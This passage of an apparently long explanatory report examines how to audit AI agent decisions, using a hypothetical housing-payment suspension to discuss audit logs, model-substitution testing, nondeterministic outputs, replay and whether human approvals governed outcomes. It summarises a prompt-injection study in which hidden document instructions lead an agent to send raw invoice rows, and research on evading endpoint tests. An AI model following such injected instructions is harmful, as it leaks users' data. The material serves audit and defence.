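The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is a likely source of common formats for these records. Its proposals start as Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless updated or replaced and may be cited only as work in progress.

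*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents can prove their identity and obtain permissions using existing standards. Engineers from AWS, Okta and OpenAI helped write it. According to the draft's IETF status page, a working group on the identity of software services adopted the July text, and a working-group draft, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it by 9 September 2026. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, so the draft is still not a standard.

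The July text requires audit events to record at least:

- the agent's authenticated identifier;
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one;
- the resource or tool;
- the action requested and the authorization decision;
- the time and an identifier that links related events;
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision;
- any later withdrawal or restriction of access, and its cause.

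For the housing suspension, an entry with these fields could show that the decision agent, acting for a named caseworker, asked the payment tool to suspend a payment and received permission. The entry would not have to show whose payment it was or from which month it was to be suspended. Zhao, working from the September draft, found that the minimum fields still omit the arguments that determine an action's effect.

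The omission is odd, because other parts of the July text deal with such details. The text describes *transaction tokens*, short-lived permissions for a single transaction that stop working if somebody changes a detail such as the amount. A careful agency could log those details, but the minimum fields don't include them.

The draft is stricter about approvals. An agent must not treat a confirmation in its own interface as sufficient authorization. The confirmation must lead to a grant from the authorization server, which could ask the user through a phone notification. Kasselman and colleagues note that mid-task confirmations may need further design work. The draft also requires audit records to be tamper-evident, without naming a method, and leaves the policy and the compliance criteria to each organisation.

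Others have tried to supply the missing format. IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), an individual draft from July, notes that Kasselman and colleagues define no signed record of the authorization decision itself. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes a signed record that covers refusals as well as permissions.

B argues that most systems log actions, so a refusal leaves nothing to log. His draft requires the component that decides to sign a record of every decision and to protect refusals as strongly as permissions. The signed refusals would show the blocked first attempts that Nian and colleagues found missing from current traces.

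A refusal is good evidence only if the component that refused could also stop the action. B calls the alternative an *advisory* deployment, in which the system that carries out the action is free to ignore the decision. A signed refusal from such a system doesn't show that the payment continued. The draft therefore requires each record, or the declaration that governs it, to disclose:

- whether the signature dates from the decision or from a later retrieval of the record;
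- what establishes that the decision came before its effect, and whether the record's producer controls that mechanism;
- whether the producer also enforces the decision;
- where there is a deadline, the rule it comes from.

Matching records establish *correspondence*, meaning that both sides agree on what happened, but not *precedence*, meaning which event came first. The order matters because a caseworker's approval is worth much less if it came after the suspension. B prefers a single-use code, created at the moment of the decision, without which the action can't go ahead. If the payment system won't suspend a payment without such a code, and its record includes the code, then the approval must have come first, regardless of the timestamps. The code also needs an expiry date, or an approval from last year could still authorise a suspension today.

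By this test, even the compliant email in Zhao's case looks a little weaker. The approval came four seconds before the delivery, but the two times come from different systems, and the gateway didn't check the grant before delivering the email. Zhao recommends that the firm add this check, among other improvements.

B also proposes that systems write an entry when a state begins. If an entry reading "waiting for caseworker" is made when the wait starts, an auditor can interpret the gap that follows as continued waiting. This partly provides the markers for the start and end of each phase that Nian and colleagues wanted, but it can't show whether the caseworker was studying the file or had gone home.

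B's draft has less standing than the working group's because it is a first version that he submitted as an individual. It draws on experience with a working authorization system, and he has filed a patent disclosure that offers royalty-free terms. Munoz (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records*, defines a competing signed record for decisions to allow, deny or challenge an action before it takes place. Several formats are available and none is settled, so an agency would do better to secure the information now and expect to convert it later.

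### Complexity, keys and false confidence

A second record-keeper adds work. The delay for each action can be very small, as the Aegis test found, but somebody has to carry identifiers across systems, match the records, and investigate differences that often turn out to be harmless. The agency can limit this work by requiring a second record only for consequential actions, as Zhao suggests. The logs that payment systems and mail gateways already keep may serve as that record.

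Outside records can't confirm everything the agency would want to verify. The suspension and the letter reach the outside world, so outside parties naturally have records of them. The intake agent's reading was a message between two of the agency's own programs, so no bank or mail gateway recorded it, and a second copy on another of the agency's servers would still be the agency's word. A checkpoint can at least establish the date by which the entry existed.

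Keys are a more serious burden, because anyone who steals the agency's signing key can produce false entries that look genuine. B acknowledges this but puts key management outside the scope of his draft. Kasselman and colleagues give the language model no access to the agent's credentials, because a hostile document could trick it into revealing them, and they recommend credentials that expire quickly. Quick expiry improves security but makes audits harder, since an auditor may need to check a signature years after the key expired. The agency therefore has to keep its old public keys and a record of when each was in use. If a key leaks, outside checkpoints are a great help, because the thief can't change the dated fingerprints of entries made before the leak.

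Tamper evidence also doesn't show whether entries were correct when the system wrote them, though people may mistake it for proof that they were. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* reports that the tamper-evidence in its reference implementation "behaves exactly as designed". This is the designer's own test, but the result is plausible because detecting edits is a well-understood problem. A hash chain can expose a change but can't prevent one, so vendors who advertise "tamper-proof logs" overstate what the cryptography does.

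The housing agency could meet every requirement of this view and still be wrong about the claimant. Suppose the agency claimed that a caseworker had approved every suspension in March, and independent records supported the claim. The claimant's suspension would count as compliant. The chain would preserve "3,000 euros for one month" exactly as the intake agent wrote it, with a valid signature and a checkpoint from the same evening. The payslip, which the claimant's employer wrote, contradicts that entry.

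## Can the model be identified and the decision repeated?

An auditor who notices the contradiction still has to find out why the intake agent misread the payslip. The obvious approach is to give the same model the same payslip again. This requires knowing which model the agency requested, which model answered, and whether that model gives the same output each time for the same input. The auditor can learn only the first of these from the agency's log. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, chooses which model answers. Whether the output repeats depends partly on what else the provider's computers are doing at the time.

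### What a model name refers to

An *alias* is a name that a provider can move to a newer model. If the agency's software asks for "reader-latest", its log contains the same name in March and May, even if the provider switched models in April. A name tied to one version is better. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that providers typically offer such names, but that users have no practical way to verify that the model behind them stays the same.

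A *router* chooses which model handles each request, including any fallback model. The agency can log each choice if it runs the router itself, but if the provider runs it, the agency knows only what the provider reports.

Even when the name is right, the system behind it may have changed. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) lists changes that save a provider money and a customer can't see. The provider might run a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. It might shorten the hidden instructions it adds to each request, or allow the model less reasoning. Two other listed changes would matter a lot in the housing case. A provider that cuts long inputs could remove the line with the pay period, even though that line appears in the prompt in the agency's log. A provider that reuses answers to similar requests could return the reading of somebody else's payslip.

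Changes of this kind can also be accidents or sabotage. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which users of X's chatbot, Grok, received a version with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the model from choosing the most likely words, so some English prompts got replies with Thai or Chinese characters. A log of model names would not have shown any of these changes.

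The agency should keep the model name it requested, any model name and response identifier the provider returned, and the time. The returned name is only the provider's statement, and a signature would prove only that the provider made it. The identifier may be more useful, because the provider can use it to look up its own record of the request if it still has one. A contract can require the provider to keep that record, give notice before it changes a version, and announce when it will retire the model.

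### Testing an endpoint from outside

A customer can test an *endpoint*, the address that receives requests, by comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) did this in *Model Equality Testing* for four Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) Meta publishes. In the main version of the test, they requested about ten continuations of each of 25 short Wikipedia extracts and ran the published weights on the same extracts. The test compares answers position by position. If answers from the same source match each other more closely than they match answers from the other source, the two sources probably differ.

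In simulations with quantised or otherwise altered copies, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's weights. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though according to the paper no provider saw the results before publication.

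Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how a dishonest provider could get past such tests. They trained text classifiers to tell quantised copies from the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The test from *Model Equality Testing* also did no better than chance when the provider used a quantised copy for only a fifth of its answers. Asking the model its name didn't help either, because a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama made models from other companies much less likely to identify themselves correctly.

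Outright substitution is easier to detect, and it happens. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where they get them. Of 24 endpoints at three resellers, 11 failed a test that compares a model's style of answering with that of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google and about 37% through the resellers. A benefits agency would probably not buy from such a reseller, but a contractor trying to save money might.

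The cheapest test of a model's identity asks it to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 answers to each of five such questions from a trusted endpoint and compared them with 50 answers per question from the endpoint under test. They tried all 240 possible substitutions among 16 current models, including substitutions within the same family, and reliably detected most of them. For the four models in their cost analysis, the test was correct in more than 99.5% of audits and cost 0.3 to 4.8 US cents per audit.

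Miao and colleagues measured a serious weakness in the test. They kept the model the same but changed its instructions or settings in 26 ways. Even some minor changes, such as a neutral opening instruction or a slightly different temperature, often made the test report a difference. With larger changes, GPT-6 Sol failed the test every time. A failed test therefore shows that something about the service has changed, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the provider swapped the model or added a hidden instruction.

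Testing regularly is affordable too. Chauvin and colleagues used *log probabilities*, the scores some providers return for the possible next words. They checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, asking for a single word each time. They found 9 likely changes across 14 endpoints at one provider, Fireworks, or about 2.2 per endpoint per year. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks of one endpoint would cost 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints available to them through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, return these scores. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only text. It was demonstrated on 131 endpoints and cost about a thirtieth as much as alternatives.

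### From an endpoint to one past decision

All these tests compare one set of answers with another. The housing case depends on a single answer, and two different models could both have read the payslip as 3,000 euros for one month.

Suppose the provider sends 2% of requests to a smaller fallback model. A test with 250 requests would include about five answers from the fallback, probably too few to change the result. The endpoint would then pass even if the fallback had processed the claimant's payslip. Miao and colleagues can estimate the share of requests that a substitute handles, at least in simulations where that share stays constant, but they can't identify which requests it handled from that estimate.

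The date of the test also matters because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, passing in one period doesn't establish that an endpoint will be consistent later. If the agency's endpoint passed on 9 March and again on 16 March, a permanent change on 12 March is unlikely, but a temporary one remains possible. A provider could also recognise the test questions and send them to the genuine model.

The agency should still run such a test when it approves the system and every week afterwards. Each test costs only a few cents, and nobody can go back in May to collect the answers the endpoint would have given in March.

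### Why the same input can give different outputs

Even if the auditor knows that the right model is answering, the new reading may differ from the old one. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually picks each one partly at random. The *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so you would expect identical text every time.

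Karvonen and colleagues report that in 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one input through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. Outputs with different wording can still contain the same decision, so if the housing agents produced 80 texts, all of them might recommend suspension. But an auditor who expected an exact copy of the March response would probably not get one.

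The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding 0.4 and 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A model performs a huge number of these additions for every token. Providers process several customers' requests together in a *batch*, and the batch's size can affect the order in which the chip adds the numbers. The model's reading of the payslip can therefore depend on how busy the provider was. The effect is usually too small to matter. But if the tokens "one" and "two" have nearly equal scores when the model writes the number of months, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text will follow from the token that ranked higher.

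*Hawkeye* (2026) points out that the same model with the same input and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices) can give different outputs on different graphics chips. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts at temperature zero to several commercial services and to their own copies of two small models. The services' outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' copies. An auditor therefore can't treat a mismatch as proof that someone tampered with the record or swapped the model.

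### Making outputs repeatable

A provider can remove much of this variation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Thinking Machines Lab did so with *batch-invariant kernels*, low-level programs that give the same result however many requests the chip handles together. These kernels work as long as the model, software and type of chip stay the same.

*EigenAI* (2026), by the developers of a system for repeatable outputs, illustrates what else a provider has to hold constant. Their system pins the software container, the driver version and the random seeds, locks the chip's clock speed, and allows only one type of chip for each request. It records the chip type in a receipt so that a verifier can rerun the request in an identical environment.

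Keeping a decision repeatable is burdensome largely because it limits the provider's flexibility. A provider normally moves requests to whichever chips are free and installs faster software as it becomes available. It would have to keep the old software and at least one of the old chips to repeat the March reading in two years. An agency that runs a small model itself could realistically do this, but a large provider with many customers is unlikely to do it unless somebody pays.

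### Checking an output afterwards

If exact repetition is impractical, a verifier can check whether the stated model would plausibly have produced the stored output. Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for this called Token-DiFR. The verifier runs the original prompt and the stored output through a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, and measures how far each stored token is from the one the trusted copy would have chosen. An honest provider's tokens match more than 98% of the time, and when they differ, the two tokens usually had nearly equal scores.

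The method detected a heavily quantised copy almost perfectly from about 300 tokens of output. It requires nothing extra from the provider, but the verifier needs the weights, the exact settings and, unless the temperature is zero, the seed. Anyone can therefore check a model with published weights, but the provider of a private model would have to run the check or give someone else access.

A payslip reading may be only a few tokens long, which is too short to tell reliably whether the right model produced it. The agency could pool several hundred readings from March to learn whether the provider generally ran the right model that month. As with the endpoint tests, this would leave some doubt about which model read this claimant's payslip.

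Other methods need less output but more help from the provider:

- **Fingerprints of the model's internal values.** Karvonen and colleagues detected the quantised copy from just two tokens with such fingerprints, which the provider has to compute and send with each response. They show that the model could have processed this text, but not that it wrote the text.
- **Recomputing part of the work.** In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records values from inside the model for every request. The customer later recomputes selected parts in *trusted hardware*, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't alter, which lets the provider keep its weights private.
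- **Running the whole model in trusted hardware.** The hardware can then certify which model and software ran. When Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model, it reduced the output rate by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with only one. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.
- **Mathematical proofs.** A provider can prove that it ran the computation correctly without revealing the weights. This gives the strongest guarantee, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate for one earlier method of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, after 23 days of preparation.

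*FlashProve-Next* aims for proofs that anyone could check on an ordinary computer and that would cover the provider's hidden instructions. The provider would first have to publish a commitment to its exact configuration. The proposed proof tolerates a small share of tokens that break the rules, and in a long answer, the token that decides the case could be one of them.

All four methods require the provider's cooperation before the decision. If the provider kept no fingerprints or internal values and made no commitment in March, the auditor can't get them in May.

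### Twenty reruns

Suppose the auditor works with what is available in May. The provider still offers a model under the recorded name, so the auditor runs the payslip through the intake agent and the decision agent twenty times, using the recorded prompts and settings. In seventeen runs, the decision agent recommends suspension. In the other three, the intake agent detects that the payslip covers two months, and the decision agent refers the case to a caseworker.

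The reruns are informative only if the auditor starts from the payslip. If they started from the decision agent's recorded prompt, each would take an income of 3,000 euros as given, and twenty suspensions would show only that the agent can compare two numbers.

The result is good evidence of how the system behaves in May. It recommended suspension in 17 of 20 runs on this file, or 85%, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%. The manager should conclude that the mistake wasn't a one-off and look for other claimants with two-month payslips. The three referrals are just as important, because they mean that two people with identical papers could be treated differently, which a benefits agency would struggle to justify.

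The stored response, if the agency kept it, is the evidence of what happened in March. Without it, the seventeen suspensions in the reruns would make a misreading in March more likely but couldn't establish that it occurred. The provider may also have replaced the model in April, in which case all twenty reruns used its successor. The March model might have misread every such payslip, or a fallback might have misread only this one. Even twenty identical results wouldn't rule out either possibility.

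The auditor can learn more by changing one thing at a time. If the template's line about dividing the amount was missing in March, the auditor can restore it and run the payslip again. If all twenty runs then give 1,500 euros, the missing line is a likely cause. This is still an experiment on the model available in May, but the agency can learn from it what to fix.

### Which kinds of replay are feasible

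*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* describes a much easier task than the housing auditor's. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B, a model with published weights, on their own machines and identified the exact copy by a hash. They recorded the complete prompts, the raw responses, the versions of the surrounding software, the chip type and the temperature setting of zero. They also switched off any fallback to another model or service.

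A fixed rule made the decision if the model's answer was still unreadable after two repair attempts. This happened only once, and the record includes the reason, so an auditor can distinguish that decision from the ones the model made.

Even this setup doesn't guarantee identical text on a rerun. Each copy of the model handled up to 16 requests at once, and a rerun could batch them differently. But anyone with suitable chips could load the same weights and get very close, and could use a method like Token-DiFR to check whether the remaining differences look like rounding error.

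| Model | What an auditor can rerun | What the agency must have kept | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights, run by the agency | The same model, with identical output only if the software and chips match and the batch can't affect the result | The weights, prompts, settings, seed and software, with access to the same type of chip | Very little if the output is identical; otherwise, whether small differences come only from rounding |
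| Hosted and still available | The model now behind the recorded name, as many times as the budget allows | The prompts, settings, requested and returned names, and dated test results | Whether it is the model that answered in March |
| Hosted and retired | Nothing, unless the provider still has the model and agrees to run it | The raw response and everything the model received | How often the old model would have made the same mistake |

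A model with open weights can't disappear in the same way, because the agency can keep its own copy. That is an advantage for a task as narrow as reading payslips, where a small model may be good enough. If the agency prefers a hosted model, it should compare the model's retirement date with the deadline for appeals, because it can't repeat the model's reading for a claimant who appeals after that date.

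Even then, the auditor can replay part of the decision, because applying the income rule doesn't require a model. The auditor runs the stored 3,000 euros through the version of the rule that was in force and gets a suspension. With the 1,500 euros a month that the payslip supports, the payment continues under the same rule. The misreading therefore changed the outcome, whichever model was responsible.

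## Does a recorded approval show that a person controlled what happened?

The housing case had a human check between the misreading and the suspension. The record contains a caseworker's name, a time and the word "approved". If the claimant complains, the agency will probably point to that entry first.

The agency could use the entry to claim that the caseworker exercised judgement, meaning that they saw enough of the case to have a real chance of refusing. It could also use the entry to claim that the decision controlled the payment, meaning that the payment system did what the caseworker approved and would have done nothing after a refusal. Either claim can be true without the other. A caseworker might approve fifty files without opening them and still control whether each payment is made. Another might study every file for ten minutes even though their decision has no effect on the payments.

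### What an approval entry needs

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists the choices behind any approval prompt, including what the person approves, how finely it is split into separate approvals, which responses the person can give and how much information the prompt displays. These choices belong in the record because approving a whole plan isn't the same as approving one payment.

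| Field | In the housing case | Which claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Exact action and arguments | Suspend this claimant's housing payment from 1 April | Both |
| What the reviewer saw | A copy of the screen, with the payslip or only "income 3,000, limit 2,000" | Judgement |
| Responses on offer | Approve, refuse, edit, ask for more information | Judgement |
| Identity and authority | The signed-in caseworker, and the rule that lets this grade of staff suspend payments | Both |
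| Time available and taken | When the file opened, when the caseworker decided, how many cases were waiting | Judgement |
| Conditions | Only if the claimant has not sent a newer payslip | Effect |
| Expiry | The approval lapses on 31 March | Effect |
| Later changes | Any withdrawal, or any change to the action after the review | Effect |

The exact action can be hard to record. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt displayed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A person who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a set-up script, for example, authorises whatever code the script contains. In 80, the action was approved automatically, in some cases because the user had switched off all prompts. Nobody looked at the action in such cases, so the record should label the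 approval as automatic and name the person who chose the setting.

The description should also come from a source other than the agent. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) recommends showing the tool, file and recipient that a separate monitor recorded, and checking again if any of these change after the review. A grant tied to the action's arguments, as Zhao requires, would enforce that second check.

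The person who clicked "approve" may not be the person responsible. TechTarget recommends that the record also name the owner of the final decision. For the housing payment, that could be the manager who set the caseworker a target of two hundred files a day.

### Signing without reading

People were signing off on software's decisions long before AI agents existed. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. The system compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments accepted for it, and flagged claims that didn't match. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors signed these refusals in batches without opening a patient file. Internal documents showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000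 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

One doctor refused 121,000 claims in those two months. At the average speed, this would have taken her about 40 hours. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many such cases they had cleared. The company told the reporters that it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say the system let doctors reject claims without examining them.

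An average of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence that the doctors didn't exercise judgement, because nobody can open a medical file in that time. It doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since a list can be right about a blood test without a doctor's help. Somebody would have to review a sample of the refusals properly to find out how often the list was wrong.

Appeals are a poor substitute for that review. One patient, himself a doctor, fought a refusal to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, and seven months after the test an outside reviewer found it medically necessary. A congressional letter covered by ProPublica cited a reversal rate of about 80%, but for a different class of Cigna refusals. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal its fast refusals, so even an accurate reversal rate for those appeals would describe a small and unusually determined group.

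### What approval rates prove

Agents ask for approval far more often than insurers' computers did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Some of this is surely rubber-stamping, but the approval rate doesn't measure how carefully people review. If 3 in every 100 prompts are dangerous, a reviewer who refuses exactly those three has the same approval rate as one who approves them and refuses three harmless prompts by accident.

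Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than commands or because plans are more often bad.

An organisation can separate careful reviewers from careless ones by planting cases where it already knows the right answer. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

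Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. That comparison warrants caution because the testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. The 89% also covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would score 100%. Still, refusing took the testers one click, so stronger motivation alone seems unlikely to raise the 13.6% rate to a reliable level.

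The decline over a session is consistent with *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though fatigue would also produce it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If reviewers approve more actions because they are tired, a manager who sees the approval rate rise from 90% to 97% may wrongly conclude that the agent has improved.

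People outside the software industry do not seem to do much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action allowed those seven 40% of the time and spent an average of about 8 seconds on each decision.

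Another group first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. A person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Participants in every group reported having a lot of control.

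Some of these approvals may have been sensible. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested, at least 84% of participants in each group agreed. A person can use judgement in accepting a useful extra. It is harder to believe that participants used judgement when they let the assistant read private messages while it arranged a trip. Yan preregistered the main comparison between the groups, but the breakdown of who approved what was exploratory. People in the rules group also saw only the actions that their own rules had sent back to them.

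### What the reviewer saw

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better approval screen helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all fine, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the file to an earlier step.

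The housing approval is similar. The request "Suspend from April, income 3,000 euros, limit 2,000 euros" looks reasonable to a caseworker who doesn't know how the intake agent arrived at the 3,000.

Eighty volunteers each made twelve decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
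|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The description and the exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps joined into one statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people the evidence. Adding a statement of the consequence may have helped further. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, the two fullest screens did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 each.

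Review time is an unreliable measure of judgement. Volunteers with the full log took longest but approved more unsafe requests than those with the combined statement, presumably because they spent part of the time working out what had happened. A rule that caseworkers must spend at least 30 seconds on each file would mostly make them wait longer before clicking. Recorded time may also mislead in an individual case, because the caseworker could have read the paper file that morning or left the screen open during lunch.

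A reviewer may also trust a statement of the consequence instead of checking the evidence. If the housing screen read "This payslip shows 3,000 euros for one month", the caseworker would have even less reason to open the payslip. Hossain and colleagues therefore want every such statement to link to the evidence behind it. They also suggest testing whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong statements, which seems the most important experiment still to run. Their study was small, they did not preregister it, and half the requests in it were bad, a proportion real caseworkers will rarely see.

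The housing agency could run its own planted test by slipping misread payslips into the caseworkers' queue every month, with the payment tool disconnected for those files, and recording how many each caseworker refused. If a caseworker catches nine out of ten, the agency has a decent reason to rely on that person's approvals in general. The test wouldn't prove that the caseworker looked at this claimant's payslip, so the agency would also need the copy of the screen.

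### Whether the decision governed the effect

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether refused work stops and whether approved work gets done. Either result alone is easy to achieve, because software could pass every refusal test by never acting or every approval test by always acting.

They first tested three current models on shop tasks such as cancelling an order or changing an address. Each model received 100 cases, and each case was run twice from the same starting point, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the results in the shop's database, not the agent's account. The models completed 293 of 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 refused ones. With 100 cases per model, zero failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.

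The seven unfinished cases had various causes. One agent confused the customer's profile address with the address on an order. Another cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. A third asked again because it had to disclose a price difference in the exchange, which was arguably right.

The software around the model caused more trouble. An agent normally pauses while it waits for a person, so the software has to save its place and resume afterwards. Deng and colleagues found that CrewAI, a framework for building agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions when it resumed. The framework had saved the approval and the business data but had lost track of the step still waiting to run. When the researchers repaired that code, all 672 actions went through. CrewAI handled refusals correctly throughout.

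Google's agent framework had a narrower fault. When a person approved two cancellations in one reply, the framework carried out only one, but it carried out both when the person approved them in separate replies. The fault appeared in all three tasks that the researchers tried with each model.

Like ignored refusals, lost approvals can do harm. In the housing case, after the agency discovers its mistake, the next approval will be to restart the payment. If the software fails to act on it, the record will show that a caseworker approved the restart, while the claimant still has no money.

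Some approvals were no longer valid by the time the software acted on them. On a third framework, Agno, the researchers approved a bank transfer on the condition that a set reserve stayed in the account. Another authorised payment then used up the reserve. The software made the transfer anyway in all four runs with each of the three models, although the researchers had to adapt the test for two of them. In other runs, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and approved a different one, but the software executed the first transfer before it processed the new message. If an approval entry includes a condition or an expiry date, something therefore has to check it again at the moment of execution, and the record should contain the result.

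The last test covered public workflows built with n8n, a tool for connecting applications and AI models. Of the 59 workflows where the researchers could compare approval with refusal, four carried out the action that needed approval even after the person clicked "Reject". Three never checked the person's answer before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video for production and publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, but that path wrote "Approved" into the status field. All four contained an approval gate, so an inspector who checked only for a gate would have passed them.

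These results show that a genuine, correctly recorded decision can fail to control the outcome. Deng and colleagues state that the results don't estimate how common the faults are in practice. They deliberately chose cases and transitions where they expected trouble, the 672 CrewAI runs reuse 42 tasks, and every effect took place in a copy of a system or an intercepted service. An agency can check its own system by refusing a test suspension and then looking in the payment system to see whether the suspension went through anyway.

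An approval step may also come at the wrong point in the process. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces of the agent's actions, but only 6 made clear where a person could step in. The paper notes that a checkpoint placed after a payment or a message "records consent too late". The count covers only what developers have published, so some of the other systems may have well-placed checkpoints that nobody has described.

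### Recording what happened outside

Deng and colleagues recorded four things for each action: the person's decision, the call the model generated, what the software sent, and the change in the receiving system. They then looked for the first place where two of these differed, to find where the person's decision stopped determining what happened.

The method works well on a variation of the housing case. Suppose the caseworker approved suspending payments from April, but the claimant's March payment, due on 25 March, doesn't arrive either.

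| Entry on 12 March | Who wrote it | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, 10:14 | Approval service | Suspend housing payment from 1 April |
| Tool call, 10:15 | Software running the decision agent | Suspend housing payment from 1 April |
| Dispatch, 10:15 | Payment tool | Suspend housing payment; no start date |
| Confirmation, 10:15 | Payment system | Housing payment suspended from 1 March |
| Result, 10:15 | Software running the decision agent | Success |

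The approval and the tool call agree, so neither the caseworker nor the model chose March. The records first differ in the dispatch entry, where the payment tool dropped the start date. The payment system then used the first day of the current month by default. An auditor who had only the approval and the word "success" would see a suspension that a person approved and the system carried out. With the approval and the payment system's confirmation, the auditor would know the date was wrong but not which program to repair.

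These entries also show that nobody approved a suspension for March. Without that approval, the agency would owe the claimant that month's payment even if the intake agent had read her payslip correctly and her income had been over the limit.

Each retry needs its own entry. If the payment system doesn't respond, the tool will usually resend the request, even though the system may have already acted on the first one. Both attempts should contain the same identifier so that the payment system can detect the repeat and act only once. This matters more for payments than for suspensions, which do little harm if repeated. An error message doesn't prove that the action failed, since in two of the bank runs the model's provider returned one after the transfers had already gone through. The record should list the outcome as "unknown" until somebody has checked with the receiving system.

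**Partial completion** is easy to miss when one approval covers several effects. The caseworker approved a suspension and a letter. If the suspension succeeds and the letter fails, the claimant loses her payment without learning why or how long she has to appeal. Deng and colleagues use a ledger of pending work. It starts with every action the latest decision authorises, and an action is removed only when the receiving system shows it as complete. The letter would stay in the ledger until the mail system confirmed it, so a supervisor could see the next morning that it was still pending.

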